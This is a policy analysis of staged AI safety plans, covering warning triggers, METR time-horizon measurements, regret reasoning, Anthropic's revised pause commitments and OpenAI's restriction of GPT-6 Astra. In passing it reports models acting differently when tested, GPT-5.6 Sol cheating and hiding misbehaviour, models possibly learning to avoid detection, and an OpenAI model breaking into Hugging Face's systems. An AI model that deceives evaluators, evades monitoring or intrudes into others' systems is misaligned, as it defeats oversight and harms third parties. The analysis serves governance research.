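Outsiders could not check much of the investigation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it would help competitors. METR also depends on companies for access. Its agreement with OpenAI for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of the conclusions, but warns readers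 not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A threshold defined in words can be as open to dispute as one defined in numbers. Anthropic's safety policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and concluded that the company had apparently crossed that threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Both could be right about the evidence and still disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

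### How long a response takes

The 12 months used so far is an assumption, and the few dated cases suggest that the real figure depends mainly on who responds. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, after more than three years of negotiation. The Commission's power to enforce it began only two years later, on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the scientific report of the same name. The European standards bodies also missed an April 2025 deadline for standards to support the Act, which the Commission had requested in May 2023.

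Companies can respond to a warning sign during a single product launch. BISI notes that in 2025 major developers released models with stronger safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers had built the safeguards beforehand, so they responded soon after the warning sign. Comparing their response time with the AI Act's is unfair, since the Act covers many risks and was not a reaction to a single warning.

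The differences matter a great deal in the formula. These are the triggers for readiness at 160 hours if the horizon doubles every four months:

| Time from trigger to effect | Growth in the meantime | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 135 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 57 hours |
| 12 months | 8 times | 20 hours |
| 24 months | 64 times | 2.5 hours |

A government that starts drafting its law when the sign appears is in the bottom row, and its trigger has already passed, so following the staged plan now means imposing control immediately. If it passes the law in advance and leaves only the order to apply it for later, it could be in one of the upper rows. It would then need a test that works at 57 or 135 hours, but it could also set the trigger lower than the formula requires to leave a margin for error.

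### Whether the signs are good enough to wait for

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under a mandate from governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* says that waiting for perfect evidence is not always possible, but acting without enough evidence carries its own risks.

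People who think the signs are good enough can point out that a trigger does not need an exact reading. Philip Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours, and that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve. He is right on the first point, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows from 12 to 16 hours in less than two months, which a modest margin would cover. His argument about the slope is weaker, because METR and AISI have had to revise their estimates of it, and if the horizon grows faster than estimated, the notice shortens in proportion.

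In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in actual research than on benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. If benchmarks overstate what models can do in real work, a benchmark trigger would come early, which is what a planner wants from a warning. But this advantage applies mostly to messy work, and breaking into a computer system has a clear test of success, much like a benchmark task, so the gap may be small for that danger. Naam's evidence also comes from the companies, and he notes that Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data.

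The opposing case is that people have repeatedly been late to recognise warning signs they already had. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says that many of the people alarmed by METR's report on Anthropic should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had been publicly describing the same acceleration.

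Tests may also become less trustworthy as models improve. Models can change their behaviour when they are being tested, according to the press release for the international report (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

A government can respond to this by acting when in doubt, as the developers did in 2025 when they could not rule out a danger. Suppose it acts unless the whole confidence interval lies below the trigger. Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval reaching 66 hours, would then have set off even the 44-hour trigger in early 2026. If the true horizon was 12 hours and doubled every 196.5 days, the rate for which that trigger was designed, the government would have acted about a year too soon. With the losses in the AI example, a government that averages over the sign's errors has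 good reason to accept the risk of acting too early.

Even when measured early and precisely, a time horizon shows what a model can do but gives little indication of whether the model, or the people using it, will do harm. If capability grows at the same rate in the dangerous and benign scenarios, the trigger is reached in both, and the false-alarm rate is 100 percent. The staged plan is then no better than postponing controls without looking at any warning sign, because the trigger only determines when controls begin.

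The government would need evidence about behaviour to tell the scenarios apart, and such evidence is harder to turn into a trigger. In its June evaluation, METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this, because it suggested that the company would also detect worse tendencies. But METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in reported misconduct could therefore mean that models had become safer or that monitoring had stopped working, and a plan that relaxes when no warning sign appears would treat both cases the same way.

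## Phased AI policies and whether the later steps are taken

An accurate and timely warning helps only if someone then takes the planned step. A few phased AI policies have now reached the point where a later step is due, and in other cases their authors have changed the step before then. Most of the evidence comes from companies, which have been setting conditions for their own future conduct since 2023.

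### What starts the next step

The simplest phased policies schedule their steps by date. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, give the example of the EU's AI Act, whose provisions were due to take effect between 6 and 36 months after its publication. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Tying a policy step to a fixed date avoids the need to measure anything, but legislators can move the date. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, and the duties for AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting them once supporting standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The amending law of 2026, known as the Omnibus, dropped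 that condition and made those the new dates. The delay probably reflects new information about the cost of complying, since the standards bodies had missed their deadline. But companies that expect another delay have little reason to prepare, and if they are unprepared, legislators are more likely to grant one.

Under a measured threshold, a step starts when a model can do some specified thing. Holden Karnofsky described the general form in 2024 as "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must either have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Companies had already begun to make such commitments. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from September 2023, and OpenAI published a framework that December. These commitments are attractive because people who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still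 agree on what to do if it does.

Other steps depend on a review. Anthropic has now committed to publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether their benefits justify those risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted in November, explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

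An expiry clause ends a measure unless someone renews it or a condition still holds. Anthropic has promised to delay certain very capable models, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Neither this clause nor the other company promises have an end date, so the company decides when the condition has lapsed.

| What starts or ends the step | Example | Who can change it |
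|---|---|---|
| A date | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | EU legislators |
| A measured threshold | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity | OpenAI |
| A review | Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic |
| An expiry clause | Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads | Anthropic |

### Telling learning from reversal

A planner may drop a planned step after learning something new, losing the means to carry it out, or coming to want something different. The planner may also drop it only because the benchmark changed, as with the naive government in the AI example. That example suggests a way to tell these cases apart.

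Suppose the warning has appeared, and officials then learn that late controls will not cost 40, as they had expected. Their estimate of what early controls would have cost is unchanged. They use the new figure to calculate the maximum regrets twice, once with only the remaining options and once with "control now" kept as a benchmark.

| Cost of late controls | Remaining options only | "Control now" kept as a benchmark | What dropping the plan would mean |
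|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Control 30, do nothing 40 | Control 30, do nothing 60 | Neither calculation supports it |
| 40 | Control 40, do nothing 30 | Control 40, do nothing 60 | A reversal caused by the benchmark |
| 65 | Control 65, do nothing 5 | Control 65, do nothing 60 | A response to the new cost |

If late controls cost between 35 and 60, the government drops the plan only because it no longer counts early control. Above 60, the new cost justifies dropping the plan even if early control still counts. The same calculation, done with and without early control, works for other new facts.

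A minimax regret analysis takes the losses as given, so it can't show whether the policymaker's interests have changed. To find that out, an outsider has to check whose losses the figures include. For example, if a government bought shares in an AI company and began to count the company's profits, its estimate of the cost of controls would rise, even though controls would cost society no more than before.

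Organisations rarely publish figures like these, so outsiders have to rely on the organisations' stated reasons and their timing. If a planner who minimises expected loss would make the same decision for those reasons, the decision can be explained without a moving benchmark. A dropped commitment does not show that regret reasoning caused it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions minimax regret in explaining its decisions.

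### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such unconditional promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A committed planner likewise binds itself in advance to a plan it might later want to abandon.

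Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without any, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

If that is right, explaining the change does not require minimax regret. A lone pause would not make the world safer if AI is dangerous, and it would give up some of AI's benefits if AI is benign. A planner would therefore have no reason to choose it under minimax regret, expected cost or any other sensible rule.

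The argument that a lone pause would backfire rests on a forecast about competitors, part of which may be new information. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and version 3.0 gives reasoning for the argument but no evidence.

Anthropic changed its commitment before the situation it feared had occurred. OpenAI had set stricter conditions for the same problem. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to relax safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer had built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

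Changed interests could explain the decision just as well. If Anthropic paused, it would lose customers as well as influence over safety, and stronger competition increases both losses. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that the *Wall Street Journal*'s explanation, competitive pressure, was oversimplified but did not seem wrong. He adds that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Public documents do not show how much each motive mattered.

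Anthropic's change of policy loosely resembles the reversal in the AI example. Common safeguards for the whole industry may have seemed achievable in 2023, and failing to pause looks less bad once that hope has faded and only the remaining options count. But Anthropic could never have chosen common safeguards on its own, and it has kept a record of them in version 3.0, which lists the safeguards it thinks every developer should have alongside its own plans. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. So it still uses the stricter benchmark to report on risk, but no longer uses it to decide whether to pause.

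Some promises to delay remain. They depend on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
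| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which at least one strong competitor is careless. The promise to delay while in the lead is also limited in time, because waiting uses up the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and its competitors kept going, it could wait about six months at most.

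*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, stresses that the change did not weaken any safeguards already in force. By the July 2026 version, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the commitments about competitors still had their own appendix.

### OpenAI restricts Astra

At OpenAI, the planned step came due. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI planned to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to models at this level.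 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached it.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that point. OpenAI announced its decisions in three 2026 posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision or announcement |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level, and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security requirements |
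| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, keeps its largest planned training run on hold, and says that it will revise the framework |
| 28 August | It restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | It places Astra at the Critical level, judges the new safeguards sufficient for release, and limits advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first |

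The threshold was only one of the causes. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to an incident in July, when another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Whether OpenAI did what it had planned is debatable. It did not stop all development of Astra, since training and testing that met the new requirements continued. In its defence, on 7 August it had not concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and by the time it did, it had specified and tested stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as what the framework required. A critic could reply that OpenAI set the standard within a few weeks, when it already had the model, and then judged its own compliance. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also still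 working on its promised revision of the framework in mid-August, when its models were already approaching or reaching the thresholds.

Both readings are possible because the framework fixed the trigger but left most of the response open. OpenAI kept the same trigger, defining the Critical level in its August and September posts essentially as it had in April 2025.

New information explains most of the restrictions. The test results and the break-in both suggested that the models were more dangerous than OpenAI had assumed. Its later decision to resume reflects a change in its options, because it could by then train models with stronger isolation and monitoring. Its interests may have mattered too, since OpenAI wanted to sell Astra and stood to gain from finding the safeguards sufficient. But OpenAI also reported that its response was very expensive and delayed its research, and it estimated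 that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitored.

If OpenAI had made the kind of reversal that minimax regret produces, it would have carried on as before once the warning came. It did respond, but the response was partial and temporary, and OpenAI could end it whenever it chose. A false alarm would therefore have harmed the company far less than it would have under a long halt, so the case is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a long halt. OpenAI released Astra broadly soon afterwards, though by November it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

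### Regret and robustness in studies of AI policy

No published study appears to compare staged AI plans by regret. Writers on AI governance have proposed using Robust Decision Making and adaptive pathways, and have sketched simulations in which companies, governments and users interact. These are proposals for research and don't include results on which AI policies do better.

Reuel and Undheim make the most developed case for adaptive AI governance, an idea they take from environmental management. They describe traditional regulation as slow, static and shaped by few people. They recommend faster, more flexible rules that more people help to write and that regulators revise as they learn. They recognise that this could leave companies uncertain about the rules or let industry capture the regulators.

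Their main worry is that rules will be too rigid for a technology that changes within months. Dynamic inconsistency creates the opposite worry, that a rule which is easy to revise is also easy for a later government to abandon. A phased policy has to deal with both, and advice on how to do so rests for now on theory, experience in other fields and a handful of cases.

### Making the later step more likely

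A policy should fix the response along with the trigger. If it leaves the response open, officials must decide what to do once the warning has come, which is when they are most likely to repeat the whole calculation. Fixing the response is difficult because nobody knows years ahead which safeguards a future model will need. Anthropic came to regard its own lists of required controls as too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. A rough default response, with a procedure for replacing it, would solve much of this problem. For example, the rule "Stop training until an outside body approves the safeguards" needs no technical detail in advance and leaves less room for dispute than a promise to respond appropriately.

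The planner should also record which options it compared at the start and what losses it expected from each. Without this record, nobody can later do the double calculation that separates learning from reversal. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, often with reasons. In 2024, for example, it decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would prompt further tests instead of triggering stricter safeguards. It explained that it no longer thought abilities at that level required the stricter safeguards. Readers can follow this reason but have no original estimate of the losses to check it against.

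Policymakers who keep a record of closed options don't have to use the old benchmark, but they do have to admit when a decision depends on discarding it. This is the reply to the objection that the record is useless because only open options matter. A more practical problem is that the original figures may be wrong, or that the plan's supporters may have exaggerated them to protect it.

Making action the default helps because officials then have to justify stopping the response rather than starting it. OpenAI applied a version of this principle when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out danger. False alarms will then lead to unnecessary controls, but ending those controls early reduces the burden.

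Suppose controls in the AI example begin automatically after the warning, and the government lifts them halfway through the second stage if AI has proved benign. The loss from a false warning then falls from 40 to 20. After the warning, the maximum regret is 20 for controlling and 30 for doing nothing, so the government leaves the controls in place even if it measures regret only against the remaining options. Judged from the start, the plan's maximum regret falls from 40 to 30. The reversal disappears as long as the government would lift the controls on benign AI within the first three quarters of the stage. This assumes that developers can show that their systems are benign, which may be the hardest part, and that they cannot make harmful systems appear benign.

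Building capacity early makes the later step cheaper, as spending on inspectors and draft laws did in the AI example. OpenAI could respond to Astra within weeks partly because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. Its 2025 framework also promised to start work on safeguards when a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. But some of this spending will be unnecessary if AI is benign, and a developer with safeguards ready can more easily justify going ahead with a dangerous model. A government should therefore also pay for people who can examine those safeguards and order a stop, instead of relying on the developer's own defences.

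Who makes the decision matters because the people who lose most from a planned step have the strongest reason to find fault with it. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives make the main decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official responsible for the policy decide, but the board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks from other developers. At OpenAI, the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject recommendations from an internal advisory group. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, part of its safety staff, in July, but OpenAI denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

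Anthropic has started to involve outsiders. If it removes important information from a public risk report on a highly capable model, it will show a fuller version to at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot block a decision. Giving an outside body the power to decide would go further, but if that body loses nothing from a false alarm, it may impose controls too readily, and it would probably know less than the company. Giving it only the power to hold developers to their published plans would reduce the risk of unnecessary controls, but it would still depend on the developers for much of its information.

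A plan also has to allow revision for good reasons, such as new evidence about the danger, the sign or the cost of responding, but the loss of an earlier option is not enough by itself. Anthropic applies a similar principle to its safety goals, promising to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act addresses revision through procedure. A large developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

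Any organisation can find an acceptable reason for a decision it wants to make anyway. Publication will not prevent that, but it lets others compare the reason with the original record. A policy could also let stricter measures take effect at once and looser ones only after a period for public comment.

### Binding rules and bad triggers

A law that applied to every developer would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. Anthropic thinks third-party oversight of all the leading developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also proposed common standards, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026). Under their proposal, companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set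 level of capability. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

But a common rule can commit everyone to a bad trigger. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures because those figures come from its internal code.

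The AI Act already contains a trigger of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Reuel and Undheim warn that better methods could produce equally capable models with less computing, and that developers might train models to just below the limit. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the figure, although Reuel and Undheim claim that the Act has no provision for updating it. Because the Commission can change the threshold without changing the duty, an outdated figure need not make the duty useless, although companies will lobby over each change.

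Whether binding a government to a trigger does more harm than good depends on how often the trigger fails and what the government would do if unbound. If it would never act, binding it to any trigger that sometimes works is an improvement when AI is dangerous. If it would control AI from the start, then with the losses in the AI example, binding it is worse once the trigger misses more than two thirds of dangerous cases.

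A law can reduce this risk by requiring action when the trigger is met and leaving officials free to act earlier on other evidence. If a trigger misses 70 percent of dangerous cases, for example, officials who catch half of the missed cases using other evidence lower the plan's average regret when AI is dangerous from 51 to 40.5. Regret falls only if officials use this freedom, and a reluctant government can use the unmet trigger as an excuse to wait.

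Companies also promise much that binding rules don't require. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and notes that its main framework includes practices that go beyond them. The company can still withdraw these additional practices. Laws can change too, but usually with more effort. The EU needed new legislation and about eight months to postpone the AI Act's duties, whereas Anthropic's board can approve a change to its policy after consulting the trust.
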